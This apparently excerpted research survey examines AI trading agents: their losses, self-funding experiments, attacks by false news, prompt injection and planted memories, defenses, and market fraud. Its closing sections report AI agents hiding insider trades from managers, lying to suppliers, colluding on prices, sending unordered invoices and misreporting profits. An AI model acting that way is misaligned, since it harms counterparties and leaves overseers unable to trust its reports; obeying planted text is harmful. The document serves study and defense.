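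Users' settings explain much of the leverage, which rose by about 0.4× for each step on the risk slider. In 45 percent of cases, the agent calculated how far the price could move before liquidation but still chose the same size of position. Those positions were liquidated more often than the others (5.8 percent versus 1.2 percent).

The harness also influenced what the agents bought. It displayed nine markets: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three with the most trading. The agents opened 46.5 percent of their new positions in these nine, compared with 8.9 percent if they had chosen at random. They opened 290 positions in the third-biggest gainer and 160 in the fourth-biggest, which just missed the list. Barton and colleagues estimate that the display accounted for between nothing and $17,000 of the $217,000 loss, so the agents would probably have picked equally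 poor coins without it.

Barton and colleagues put more weight on profits that the agents failed to keep. In 43 percent of positions, the price moved at least 3 percent in the agent's favor at some point within 24 hours. About half of those positions still ended in a loss, and only 13 percent kept at least half of their best gain. However, prices that moved purely at random, with the volatilities in the table, would also reach a 3 percent gain within 24 hours about 42 percent of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce most of these peaks, and a trader can't tell at the time that a price has peaked.

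A simple rule for closing positions would have helped. Barton and colleagues calculated how the same positions would have done with two automatic orders attached from the start, one to sell after a 2 percent loss and one to sell after a 4 percent gain. The average result improved by 39 basis points, or $19.50 on a $5,000 position, with a 95 percent range of roughly 21 to 57 basis points. About 60 percent of the improvement came from preventing liquidations. At 5× leverage, a 2 percent loss on a position costs the agent 10 percent of its margin, while liquidation costs it nearly all of it.

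Even so, the rule only made the losses smaller, because better exits can protect an agent's edge but these agents had none. The group tried 16 ways of closing positions, and the best still lost an average of 9.5 basis points, though the uncertainty range included a small profit.

The automatic orders can also fail. In one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without the protection their agents had requested.

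### Whether a better model would have helped

The group also used the 416 situations from its cost comparison to test whether more capable models would have traded better. For each situation, it measured how far a model's choice fell short of the best trade available. The average shortfall was between 263.3 and 264.4 basis points for all three models, a difference far too small to separate them.

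A further test required the models to choose a trade even when they might have preferred to stay out. Their choices ranked between the 48.6th and 50.8th percentile of the available trades, no better than random picks, which would average the 50th. When the researchers repeated the same situation three times, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35 percent of cases and the two Qwen models changed theirs in 90 to 95 percent, but Claude's choices were no more profitable.

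This is fairly strong evidence that a better model can't profit from the information this harness supplied, at least over a few hours. It is much weaker evidence about models that can gather their own information or write their own software, because the replay used fixed situations and allowed neither. The live agents could ask a research assistant for recommendations, but the 120 recommendations the group checked had no measurable value. Models stronger than Fable 5 have also come out since the June replay.

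Picking the agents with the best records would not have helped either. The correlation between agents' rankings in one period and the next was 0.02, so past rankings predicted later ones no better than guessing. Some agents also followed outdated instructions. One opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later.

### How easily luck passes for skill

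The group has withdrawn three of its findings, including two claims that a particular kind of agent was the only profitable one. Barton and colleagues turned these mistakes into 17 rules for testing trading agents, several of which apply to almost any claim that an agent makes money.

One rule is to count days instead of trades. Positions that agents open on the same day depend on the same market movements, so a thousand trades in a week are closer to seven independent observations than to a thousand. When the group treated each position as independent, its margins of error were about 2.5 times too narrow.

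Another precaution is to run identical agents against each other first. Agents with exactly the same instructions ended about $3,500 apart, so a smaller gap between two different designs is not evidence that one is better. Starting the same agent 15 minutes earlier or later could turn a loss of $88 into a gain of $21. Researchers should also decide in advance when to stop and judge the result. In one of the group's tests, the probability that luck could explain the finding was first 0.7 percent, then 19 percent, then 2.8 percent as more data arrived, so researchers who stopped when the figure was low could have claimed a discovery.

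The rules also require researchers to calculate profits from executed orders, because agents' reports of their own results are unreliable. Some DXAP agents reported income from funding payments that the paper-trading accounts never made. The calculation must also include open positions, or an agent can look successful by closing profitable positions and keeping losing ones.

The group's records are limited because they come from one laboratory and almost entirely from Qwen models. Users' settings also determined much of the agents' behavior, and an agent that chose its own leverage might do better or worse. The DXAP paper accounts didn't include slippage or funding and liquidated positions later than Hyperliquid would have, so real losses would probably have been larger. But the group runs these products and has an incentive to make them look good, which makes its report of heavy losses more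 believable.

### Funds whose shares an AI chooses

Investment funds have longer records and must publish their results. Intelligent Alpha, the firm that tests models on earnings forecasts, has run a fund with the ticker GPT since September 2024. The fund tests AI stock picking under human supervision. According to ETF Database's *Intelligent Alpha Atlas ETF*, a human analyst sets the portfolio's structure and concentration limits, and AI then selects 60 to 90 large companies from around the world.

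The Intelligent Alpha Atlas ETF gained 24.9 percent in 2025, according to PortfoliosLab, while the S&P 500 returned about 18 percent. In mid-June 2026, ETF Database listed a gain of 27.1 percent over the previous year, about twice the average for comparable funds. By December 3, the one-year gain had fallen to 2.7 percent, and the fund had lost 9 percent in three months, according to ETF Central's *Intelligent Alpha Atlas ETF*.

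From its launch to the end of October, the fund returned 14.8 percent a year. ETF Research Center calculates that it moved by about 1.22 percent for every 1 percent move in the S&P 500, so some of that return came from taking extra risk. PortfoliosLab estimated its alpha at 0.56 percent a year up to the summer, before the recent losses. The standard error of that estimate is roughly 9 percentage points, because the fund is so volatile and has less than two years of data, so the estimate can't show whether the AI has any skill.

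The fund charges 0.69 percent a year on $21 million of assets, or about $145,000, whether or not it beats the market. That would pay for 16 agents running all year at a dollar an hour each, before the costs of running a regulated fund. An agent that persuaded people to let it manage their money would have a much steadier income than one trading $10,000 of its own, though it would again depend on customers.

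AIEQ, an American fund, has used machine learning to choose shares since October 2017. It fell well behind the S&P 500 over its first five years. But it began with older technology, so those results are weak evidence of how well current language models would trade.

### Agents told to pay their own bills

A few developers have tried to make agents support themselves. Automaton, which Sigil Wen released in February 2026 as part of a system called Conway, attracted the most attention. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) describes an agent with a crypto wallet that can rent servers, buy domain names and pay for its own model calls without a person approving each step. It spends less when its balance runs low and shuts down when the balance reaches zero, which is part of Conway's definition of an automaton.

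Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* noted that nobody had yet verified whether Conway's cloud service worked at any meaningful scale, and gave no earnings figures for any automaton.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents $600 each and left them to find ways to survive. None earned enough to do so before the money ran out, and the researchers began paying each an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent called sami, the first income any of the agents had earned outside an assigned task. Sami's own accounts (samiopenlife, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*) show costs of about $30 a day.

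A developer in Poland gave another agent a server, 21.50 USDC and the job of paying for itself. Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself?* reports that the wallet held 22.61 USDC a month later, a balance the developer checked on the blockchain. The agent had earned $1.11, while the server, at about $10 a day, had cost roughly $300. The agent was good at the work it found, but hardly anyone was paying. It entered 50 competitions for paid tasks and won two, one against 128 people.

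Neither sami nor the Polish agent earned its money by trading. A few agents on Build or Die, a platform where agents had to earn enough to cover their model calls, did look for trading profits. The platform's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that stopped running. One scanned exchanges for arbitrage and reported finding a price gap, but its user shut it down before it made a trade. Another followed trends in crypto finance for about 200 sessions until its budget ran out. The list includes only agents that stopped, so it can't show what share of agents failed.

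The agents that did pay for their computing mostly did so by selling their own tokens. In Spore.fun, an experiment that began in December 2024, each agent issued a memecoin and used the proceeds to rent its servers. An agent could create offspring once its coin reached a total value of $500,000, and otherwise it had to shut down. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, found that the original agent had 13 descendants over four generations, but only the original was still running in May 2025. Its wallet held $114,072, enough to run for 13 years at a dollar an hour if it could have spent the full amount. But this was closer to fundraising than to trading, because the money came from people who bought the agent's coin during a craze for AI tokens.

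*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) used blockchain records to study 11 projects that presented themselves as AI agents and held pools of crypto. By the end of February 2026, the pools had gained $34.3 million on paper, while the 925,323 people who had bought the projects' own tokens had lost a combined $191.7 million. The median buyer did not make money on any of the 11 projects.

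The $34.3 million gain isn't good evidence of trading skill. The pools held many small tokens that would be hard to sell at the listed price, and results varied widely, with several of the smaller pools losing money. The blockchain records also don't make clear how much of the trading any AI did. In interviews, the developers of ElizaOS, the software behind seven of the projects, said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight.

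## What happens when others try to exploit a trading agent

Someone who tricks a trading agent can profit without access to its account, by selling to it at too high a price or buying from it at too low a price, whereas tricking a chatbot usually brings little gain. Many trading agents also read news and social media posts, which strangers can write for almost nothing. A program that uses only prices is harder to mislead, because moving a price takes real trades.

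False reports moved markets long before language models existed. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured the president. American shares lost about $136 billion in value within three minutes, though they soon recovered (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Fake News, Real Crashes*).

### False news

Wang and Saxena built a simple agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model. The agent received prices, chart indicators and news for each of 15 American stocks and chose whether to buy, sell or hold. When the researchers added a false item to the news, the agent's decision changed 62 percent of the time. It did not change in any of 150 repeat runs without a false item.

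Two short reports of serious trouble at the company changed the agent's decision for every stock in every run. The agent seemed to respond more to how a report looked than to what it claimed, because one of these reports had no effect once the researchers removed its surface signs of credibility. Adding 240 ordinary headlines to the feed didn't protect the agent. News about the wrong company changed its decision only 7 percent of the time.

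More capable models resisted some attacks but not others. In a test of five of the strongest attacks, GPT-4o-mini changed its decision 65 percent of the time, GPT-4o 44 percent and GPT-5 45 percent. GPT-5 ignored reports of serious trouble for the two stocks in which it had no position, but often acted on such reports for the other three.

A further test used 12 false reports that had worked well on the original agent. When mixed in with real headlines, the reports changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions 46 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 72 percent. Claude had ignored all 12 when they were labeled as adversarial, so tests that label false news can make a model look much safer than it is.

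These tests didn't include the leading models of late 2026. The agents also had no tools, so they couldn't search for a second report or look at the company's website. An agent that can do both should be harder to fool, but these studies didn't measure how much harder.

### What false news does to returns

An attacker can control whether an agent buys or sells without necessarily making it lose money, because the result depends on how the market moves. Wang and Saxena simulated two months of trading in six stocks, with $10,000 of the agent's own money and $10,000 borrowed. Repeated false good news left the agent an average of $1,309 better off than without the attack, mostly because one stock rose sharply, but it also increased the largest drawdown by 7.9 percentage points. Repeated false bad news cost the agent an average of $309.

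*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer loss. An agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large American stocks in a one-month backtest without fees. It gained 7.8 percent without news, 11.6 percent with real news and 5.3 percent when the researchers added false news. The false news therefore cost it about $316 and left it with a smaller gain than it made with no news. However, one month is very short, and identical agents in other tests have finished several percentage points apart.

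*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) describes the longest simulation, which covers 14 months. It tested a trading program that combined price forecasts with a small language model's scores of headlines. The program gained 7.9 percent without the headlines and 19.2 percent with them. The researchers then altered the headlines about one company on a single day, in ways a human reader wouldn't notice, and repeated the simulation for each company on each day it had news.

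One kind of alteration reduced the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points, and another by 3.2. In the worst case the return fell by 17.7 points, and in the best case it rose by 4.6. Even after an average attack, the program would have earned about twice as much as it did without reading news.

The 3.7-point loss came from an alteration that stopped the program from recognizing which company the headlines were about. A one-day failure of the news feed would probably have done the same damage. The program was fragile because one missed trade changed how much money it had for later ones. A different trading program might recover more easily.

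### Hidden instructions and false memories

An attacker can also hide a command in text that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Wang and Saxena found that these commands changed their agent's trades only 14 percent of the time, far less often than false news did. The agent's job was to act on news, so it was more likely to accept a false report than an order to ignore its instructions.

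Commands from outsiders are more dangerous when an agent can send money. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), most of them at Princeton University, tested an agent running on ElizaOS software. They connected it to a wallet and to the social network X, then asked it for money in a public reply. It sent them 0.001 ether, worth a couple of dollars. Marking outside text as information rather than instructions stopped this attack.

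The same defense failed against false memories. ElizaOS kept a history of past conversations and shared it across users and platforms. The researchers planted a false record through one chat service. When someone later requested a transfer on X, the agent sent the funds to the researchers' address instead of the intended one.

The researchers then tested four models on 135 crypto tasks, using more than 500 attacks. Commands hidden in outside data almost never worked on the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false memories worked 55 percent of the time. The false memories were already in the agent's records when each test began, so the result doesn't show how often an outsider could put them there. The models also date from early 2025 or earlier.

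False records can cause large losses even if the model reasons well about them. In one of Yan and colleagues' tests, an agent's records kept showing that it owned a stock it had already sold. The agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, kept selling and built up a bet against the stock while its price rose. It lost 61 percent of its $5,000 in a month. A more flexible agent, whose records falsely showed that it owned none of a stock, kept buying it and gained 9.8 percent instead of 7.8 percent because the price rose.

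An attacker would need access to the agent's software to change those records, but an ordinary bug could have the same effect. The agent could largely avoid the problem by checking its holdings directly with the exchange or blockchain before each trade.

### Rivals who learn an agent's habits

An agent whose trades are predictable can also lose money to someone who never sends it any text. If it buys the same token at the start of every hour, another trader can buy just beforehand and sell to it at a higher price. On a public blockchain, anyone can study an agent's past trades to find such a pattern. This risk is in addition to ordinary adverse selection, in which other traders know more than the agent about what the asset is worth.

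Agents can develop such patterns without being told to. In tests before their memecoin market opened, Barton and colleagues found that some agents treated the number of rounds since their last trade as a reason to trade again. The researchers reduced this by forbidding fixed rhythms and removing repetitive entries from the agents' memory.

Agents running the same model can also misunderstand the same thing at the same time. When the price of a token called DOGPANTS crashed in one test, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although the rules entitled holders to compensation. A trader who had read the rules correctly could have bought from them cheaply. Anyone who could predict the herd buying in the live market would have had a similar opportunity.

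Controlled tests have only partly examined this danger. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on cryptocurrency trading using historical prices, some of them altered to add noise or false trading signals. Seven models scored about 33 out of 100 in every version, probably because they hardly traded or just bought and held. Gemma3-27B scored highest on the original prices, with 62.7, but fell to 34.2 with added noise. Three others, including GPT-5.2, traded actively and scored about 47 in every version.

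The false signals in that test were the same whatever the agent did. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* describes a 2026 marketplace simulation with more adaptive opponents. Some DeepSeek-V3 agents tried to harm honest traders, and the researchers rewrote the attackers' instructions six times to make them more effective. The most effective version combined false messages with offers meant to waste the honest traders' resources, and left those traders 13.3 percent worse off by the simulation's measure. But the researchers did much of the adapting, and the attackers did not try to trade ahead of anyone.

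In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), language models that set prices for sellers earned more than standard learning algorithms by exploiting those algorithms while they were still learning. A trading agent could similarly exploit its rivals or be exploited by them. None of these studies tested what happens when an opponent watches an agent for months and then trades against its habits in a real market.

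### The AIXBT theft

The best-known loss involving a crypto agent was mainly an account break-in. On March 18, 2025, AIXBT, an agent that posts commentary on crypto markets, lost about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the agent's maintainer said a hacker had gained access to its dashboard, the control panel used to instruct it. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) adds that malicious prompts then triggered the transfer.

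The agent followed a thief's instructions, but they came through a channel meant for its operators, so the case is weak evidence that a stranger could have obtained the money through public posts. A better model might have questioned such a large payment, but stronger login security would have stopped the theft earlier. This single break-in cost $100,000, enough to run an agent for more than 11 years at a dollar an hour.

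### Defenses and what they cost

Checking sources is the most direct defense against false news, but few systems do it well. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed 15 academic designs and found none that both verified a news item's source and compared the item with other outlets' reports. Wang and Saxena argue that software can't detect false news from the text alone, because a false report can be worded exactly like a true one.

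An agent could wait for an official company filing or a second, independent report before trading. The delay matters little if the agent plans to hold a stock for months, but it may remove the whole profit from trading on breaking news. The agent could also stop reading social media, which *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) identifies as the easiest source to attack. Comparing news with past market data is another partial defense, which made false stories less effective against the Bitcoin-trading agents in *AutoRedTrader* (2026).

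Separating the model that reads the news from the one that places orders can make a trading agent harder to mislead. Wang and Saxena tested a design in which three analyst models gave separate opinions, a fourth model combined them and a fifth decided whether to trade. False items and misleading arguments changed 9 percent of its decisions, compared with 75 percent for a single model in the same test. Having three analyst models debate before a trader model decided barely helped. It still changed 74 percent of its decisions, because the analysts tended to agree on the false story.

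The safer design makes five model calls for each decision. At the price of Barton and colleagues' cheaper calls, hourly decisions would cost about $870 a year, compared with $174 for one call per decision. The test also can't show how many good trades the extra caution would prevent, because only one of its eight stocks led to a trade when there was no attack.

Training a model to ignore false memories also worked in a limited test. Patlan and colleagues trained a small open model on examples of these attacks, which cut the attacks' success rate on simple tasks from 85 percent to 1.7 percent without making the model less useful. They did not test the trained model on longer tasks, and an agent that rents a commercial model may not be able to retrain it.

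Fixed limits on trade size reduce losses even when the model is completely fooled. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a false report could lead the agent to trade about $16,000 of its $20,000 in buying power. Limiting each trade to 10 percent of buying power would have reduced that to $2,000, so the agent would lose $100 instead of $800 if the price fell 5 percent. The same limit would reduce the profit from a real opportunity just as much. The agent would also need a daily limit, because an attacker could fool it repeatedly.

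Barton and colleagues enforced limits on trade size and slippage outside the model, and their agents had no power to withdraw money. A self-funding agent can't give up that power entirely, because it has to pay its bills. It could keep a week's running costs, $168 at a dollar an hour, in a separate wallet that an ordinary program refills on a fixed schedule. Someone who tricked the model into sending money could take only what was in that wallet. The rest of the bankroll would still be at risk from bad trades, such as buying a worthless token from the attacker. A list of approved tokens would reduce that risk but exclude many of the small markets where an agent might find an edge.

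Random timing would make an agent's orders harder to predict, though none of these studies tested it. The price of a token with 60 percent yearly volatility typically moves about 0.45 percent in half an hour, about as often in the agent's favor as against it. A slow strategy could accept a delay of that length, but an agent trying to capture an arbitrage that lasts 16 seconds would miss it.

### How much exploitation could cost in a year

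An agent's average yearly loss depends on how many attacks reach it, how often they succeed and how much each success costs. The studies measure how often attacks succeed and give rough estimates of the cost, but nobody has measured how often real agents are attacked. Paper trading can't provide that figure, because nobody can profit by misleading an agent that trades pretend money.

Even one successful attack a year could cut an agent's profit and make it more likely to go broke. The agent in the earlier example has $10,000, an average trading profit of $2,000 a year and running costs of $1,000. If it lost 3.5 percent of its bankroll to an attack each year, roughly the average in Rizvani and colleagues' simulation, its yearly profit after costs would fall from $1,000 to $650. By the ruin formula, its chance of eventually going broke would rise from 29 to 44 percent.

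A small agent may not attract much attention from market manipulators. Wang and Saxena estimate that each agent misled by a false report would lose only $5 to $20 to slippage on its order, and an attacker would need capital and a brokerage account to collect that money. But a report that misled 1,000 agents at once could bring in about $10,000. A thief who can empty a wallet doesn't need to mislead so many agents, so theft is probably a bigger risk than false news for a small agent that trades alone.

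## Manipulation and fraud compared with honest trading

To profit, an honest agent has to find a mispriced asset before its competitors do. A dishonest agent could instead mislead other traders about what an asset is worth, or trade on confidential information it has no right to use. These schemes harm people, and they aren't necessarily more profitable than honest trading because they carry their own costs and risks.

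In a pump-and-dump scheme, organizers buy an asset, promote it to drive up the price, and sell to the people they attracted. Wash trading means trading with oneself, usually through several accounts, to make an asset look popular. Spoofing means placing orders one plans to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. In a rug pull, the creators of a new token sell their holdings or withdraw the money behind it, and the price collapses. Insider trading means trading on important confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. Theft by exploiting flaws in a program's code is a different activity from trading.

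### Pump groups

Most crypto pump groups recruit through chat apps such as Telegram. *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme* (2018) describes the organizers as the ones who benefit, because they know in advance which coin will be pumped, while many followers buy after the price has already risen. In the groups that *The Doge of Wall Street* (2021) examined, higher-ranked followers usually learned the coin's name half a second to a second before those one level below them.

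Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues (2026), in *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens*, studied 3,677 operations that 83 Telegram channels advertised as pumps between May 2021 and January 2025. In 71.5 percent of these operations, subscribers could buy the target token but not sell it, so most of the advertised pumps were not actually pumps.

| Group | Share that gained | Average gain | Average loss |
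|---|---|---|---|
| Creators of unsellable tokens | 99.3% | $2,721 | $10 |
| Buyers of unsellable tokens | 13.7% | $13 | $111 |
| Early buyers in real pumps | 60.4% | $481 | $225 |
| Late buyers in real pumps | 13.4% | $351 | $138 |

Early buyers in real pumps made an average of about $200 each after losses are counted. Some were probably organizers and others ordinary holders of the coin, so the organizers may have made more than the average.

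The unsellable tokens were much more profitable. Cernera and colleagues traced money through 27 linked operations that started with roughly $14,000 in crypto and made $80,069 in 45 days, or about $1,780 a day. But the two channels that promoted the tokens already had subscribers. An agent without an audience would have had nobody to sell to, and the profit figures don't include the cost of attracting subscribers.

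Honest agents can protect themselves from this fraud. Cernera and colleagues released a tool that simulates buying and then selling a token before the user spends any money.

### Token launches

Pump.fun, a platform on Solana, lets anyone create a token within seconds. *Manufactured Authenticity* (Long and Huang, 2026) reports more than 11.9 million launches there by mid-2025. About 98.6 percent of the tokens never attracted enough purchases to move to an open exchange.

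*Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026) points out that token creators have an advantage over other traders because they can be among the first buyers and receive part of the trading fees. In *Decompose Market Manipulation Strategies*, Ding, Luo and Xu examined 6,000 Pump.fun coins from before and after the launch of Donald Trump's memecoin in January 2025. Creators who didn't hide their early purchases made an average of $104 per coin, while other traders lost an average of $6.37. Wash trading was associated with about $432 more per coin for the creator, though the creators who used it may have differed in other ways.

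At an average of $104, one launch would pay for about four days of an agent that costs a dollar an hour. But that average comes from a period of unusual enthusiasm for memecoins, and it probably depends on a few coins that did very well.

Profits from repeated fraud have been very uneven. *From Hype to Collapse* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) classified 76,469 of 100,063 new Solana tokens from the first half of 2025 as rug pulls. Attackers took at least $151 million. Of the 78 large groups it identified, the most profitable made $988,894. The mean profit was $56,504, but the median was only $5,052, or about $28 a day over the six months. That would barely cover the cost of running one agent at a dollar an hour, and the typical group had used about 48 tokens to make it. The study also left out Pump.fun tokens that never reached an open market, so it missed most of the failures.

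The most successful creators made far more. Protos' *Over 50% of Pump Fun token traders lost money this month, report* describes an analysis in which the top 250 creator wallets made $79 million. That is an average of $316,000 per wallet, or about $400 for each of the 194,000 tokens they launched over six months. But these were the best 250 out of millions of creator wallets, so their results are a poor guide to what a new creator could expect.

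*Serial Rug-Pull-Like Exits on Pump.fun* (Gafarov, 2026) avoided this problem by counting every launch by groups that repeatedly sold into sharp collapses. The groups' cash flow was positive in most of the periods studied and negative in a few. The negative results were sensitive to how Gafarov defined a group and to trading costs of about 2 percent per trade, and the records can't show a group's full profit. Still, a creator with several big successes could lose much of the proceeds on other launches.

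Evidence conflicts on how many buyers make money. Loke, in *Pump.fun Traders Are Making a Comeback*, calculates that the share of wallets making a profit rose from 30 percent in June 2025 to 73 percent in April 2026. The calculation excludes tokens that people bought and never sold, many of which are worthless. The analysis that Protos reported found that 50.6 percent of wallets lost money in March 2026, compared with 30 percent in Loke's figures for that month. If many unsuccessful traders have left, as Loke suggests, fraudulent creators now have fewer easy victims.

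An audience can be worth more than trading skill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that about 66 percent of the 1.48 million wallets that bought Trump's memecoin had lost money by the end of June 2026, while Trump had made hundreds of millions of dollars. The coin was openly promoted, but it shows how much a famous person can earn from buyers who mostly lose, and an unknown agent has no such following.

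### Fake trades and fake orders

Wash trading makes no money by itself, because one account's gain is another's loss and both pay fees. It is profitable only if the false activity attracts real buyers. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) found that among delisted memecoins whose promoters had cashed out at buyers' expense, 87 percent had earlier shown artificial growth.

Some firms have sold wash trading as a service. Gotbit's founder received an eight-month prison sentence in the United States in 2025, and the firm gave up about $23 million in crypto. CLS Global agreed to fake trading in a token the FBI had created as a trap, and had to pay about $428,000.

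Spoofing cases involve larger markets. Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, used a program to make about $1.4 million in roughly three months of 2011 and later received a three-year prison sentence. In 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing in metals and government bonds, more than five times the $172 million in gains it had to return. These cases can't show what spoofers usually earn or how many escape punishment, because they are ones that prosecutors or regulators won. An agent with a few thousand dollars would struggle to place orders large enough to mislead anyone in a major market.

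### Inside knowledge on prediction markets

Insider trading requires secret information but no audience. The Army sergeant charged in April 2026 had bet about $33,000 on the capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro, according to the Washington Examiner's *Soldier charged for allegedly pocketing $400K on Maduro raid bet* (2026). Prosecutors say the bets won more than twelve times that amount. In a second case, described in the ABC News article *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026), a Google employee allegedly made more than $1 million by betting on what people were searching for. Both people had access to the information through their jobs.

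An independent agent would normally have no such access, but an AI assistant that reads a company's documents might. Trading on what it read could expose its owner to the same charges.

Large bets on unlikely outcomes may indicate how common insider trading is. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined bets of at least $2,500 at prices of 35 cents or less. These bets won 14 percent of the time overall, 25 percent in politics and 52 percent in military markets. Staking the same amount on each military bet would have earned a profit of at least 49 percent before fees. The group warns that this is not proof of insider trading, since the public may have underestimated the chance of war. Many of the bets may also have depended on the same few events.

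The group's further analysis, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, published in August 2026, identified 152 likely insider accounts in military markets. Together they had won more than $8 million, or about $53,000 each. Their average return was 132 percent, while high-volume traders lost 2 percent and bots lost 1 percent. But the group had selected accounts that won at least 75 percent of their long-shot bets, so they were bound to look successful. Some may have been lucky rather than informed, and insiders whose information proved wrong would not have qualified.

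High-volume traders and bots often copied the bets of suspected insiders. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) mentions copycat bets of $200,000 and $100,000 before the bombing of Iran. Bots as a group still lost money, so an agent should not assume it could make a living this way.

Most suspicious profits are much smaller than the famous ones. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites a study by Mitts and Ofir that flagged 210,718 combinations of an account and a market, with a total profit of $143 million, or about $680 each on average. By contrast, *ForesightFlow* (2026) reports that six new accounts made roughly $1.2 million from the February 2026 strike on Iran.

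Exchanges and regulators are now watching more closely. Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026) reports that the charges against the sergeant were the first that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, had brought for insider trading on event contracts. Polymarket told Fortune (2026) that it had spotted the trading and alerted the Justice Department. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) describes many more referrals. Kalshi was also examining a handful of small bets, according to KGTV's *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026).

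The 2026 charges don't yet show what penalties to expect. In an earlier crypto case, Ishan Wahi, then a Coinbase manager, tipped off two others about which tokens the exchange would list. The trades made about $1.5 million, and Wahi received a two-year prison sentence in 2023.

### Collusion without communication

Trading programs could also earn more by competing less with one another. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several learning algorithms had the same private information about an asset. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

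Traders who have the same information normally compete by trading heavily, which moves the price and uses up most of the profit. The algorithms learned to trade less, which kept profits higher for all of them. When prices contained little random noise, an algorithm could detect from the price that a rival had traded more than usual. It then traded heavily too, which made the rival's extra trading unprofitable.

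In noisier markets, the algorithms reached a similar result by mistake. If an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, the algorithm avoided aggressive trades from then on, so it never learned that they were profitable on average.

This is good evidence that collusive profits don't require a secret agreement. But there were only a few algorithms, and they had valuable information and traded together for a very long time. In a real market, a newcomer could take the profit they left untaken. Agents running on the same model don't necessarily hold back either, since those in the DX Research Group's memecoin market rushed to buy the same tokens. A small agent would have too little influence on prices to gain much from trading less.

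### What models do when told to make money

In 2023 the research organization Apollo Research tested whether GPT-4 would trade illegally. The model managed a portfolio for a fictional firm that was under pressure to improve its results. The model's manager had said that insider trading was forbidden, but when GPT-4 received a tip about an unannounced merger, it traded on the tip in about three-quarters of the runs. It usually hid the real reason for the trade when it reported to the manager.

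GPT-4 is now very old, and developers have since trained models to avoid this kind of behavior. In a 2025 study by Apollo and OpenAI, such training reduced hidden rule-breaking by the model o3 from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across tests that covered much more than trading. The trained model also recognized more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

Some newer models still deceived people when their instructions emphasized profit. In February 2026, the company Andon Labs reported on a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending-machine business and was told to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and didn't pay it, lied to suppliers and coordinated prices with competitors. It also made more money than any earlier model in the test, but Andon Labs did not measure how much of that came from dishonesty.

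AI agents earned nothing from dishonest billing in a test with real people. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered, and Grok 4.5 sent another $81 in unsolicited invoices. When Bottleneck Labs discovered the invoices, it canceled them all and stopped both agents.

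The seven agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites. They had no revenue and spent about $2,800 on model calls. Some of the invoices might have brought in money if nobody had intervened. Even so, the agents found it much easier to send messages than to gain an audience, which most token frauds need. None of them was running a trading scheme, so the test can't show how well an agent would manipulate a market.

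### Whether dishonesty pays better

The table compares some of the measured results. The figures cover different periods and groups, so they are only a rough guide.

| Activity | Starting money | Gain | Spread of results | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending USDC on Aave | $289,000 to earn $24 a day | 3.03% a year | Narrow unless the platform or token fails | Capital |
| Polymarket share conversions | Not measured | About $110 a day for the top ten accounts | Ten accounts made most of the profit | Acting before competitors |
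| Unsellable tokens | About $14,000 in one traced case | $2,721 per operation | 99.3% of creators gained | An audience |
| Repeated rug pulls | Under $20 to create a token, plus trading money | Median of $28 a day per large group | $6.50 to $988,894 in six months | Finding new buyers |
| Suspected insider bets on military events | About $33,000 in the sergeant's case | About $53,000 per account | Unknown, since researchers selected winners | A secret |

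Someone with a large audience or a valuable secret can make more from fraud than nearly any small honest trader. An agent with neither would be competing with millions of other token creators. The median large rug-pull group earned about a quarter as much per day as the top Polymarket conversion accounts, although a typical honest trader often loses money.

Fraud also adds the risk of losing everything at once. Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens held in a particular wallet, though nobody has measured how often dishonest agents have their funds frozen. Blockchain records are permanent, so investigators can study them years later. Cernera and colleagues linked about 63 percent of the unsellable-token schemes to other schemes by following payments after each operation. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective could not identify the owners of the accounts it suspected, but prosecutors can demand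 customer records from exchanges.

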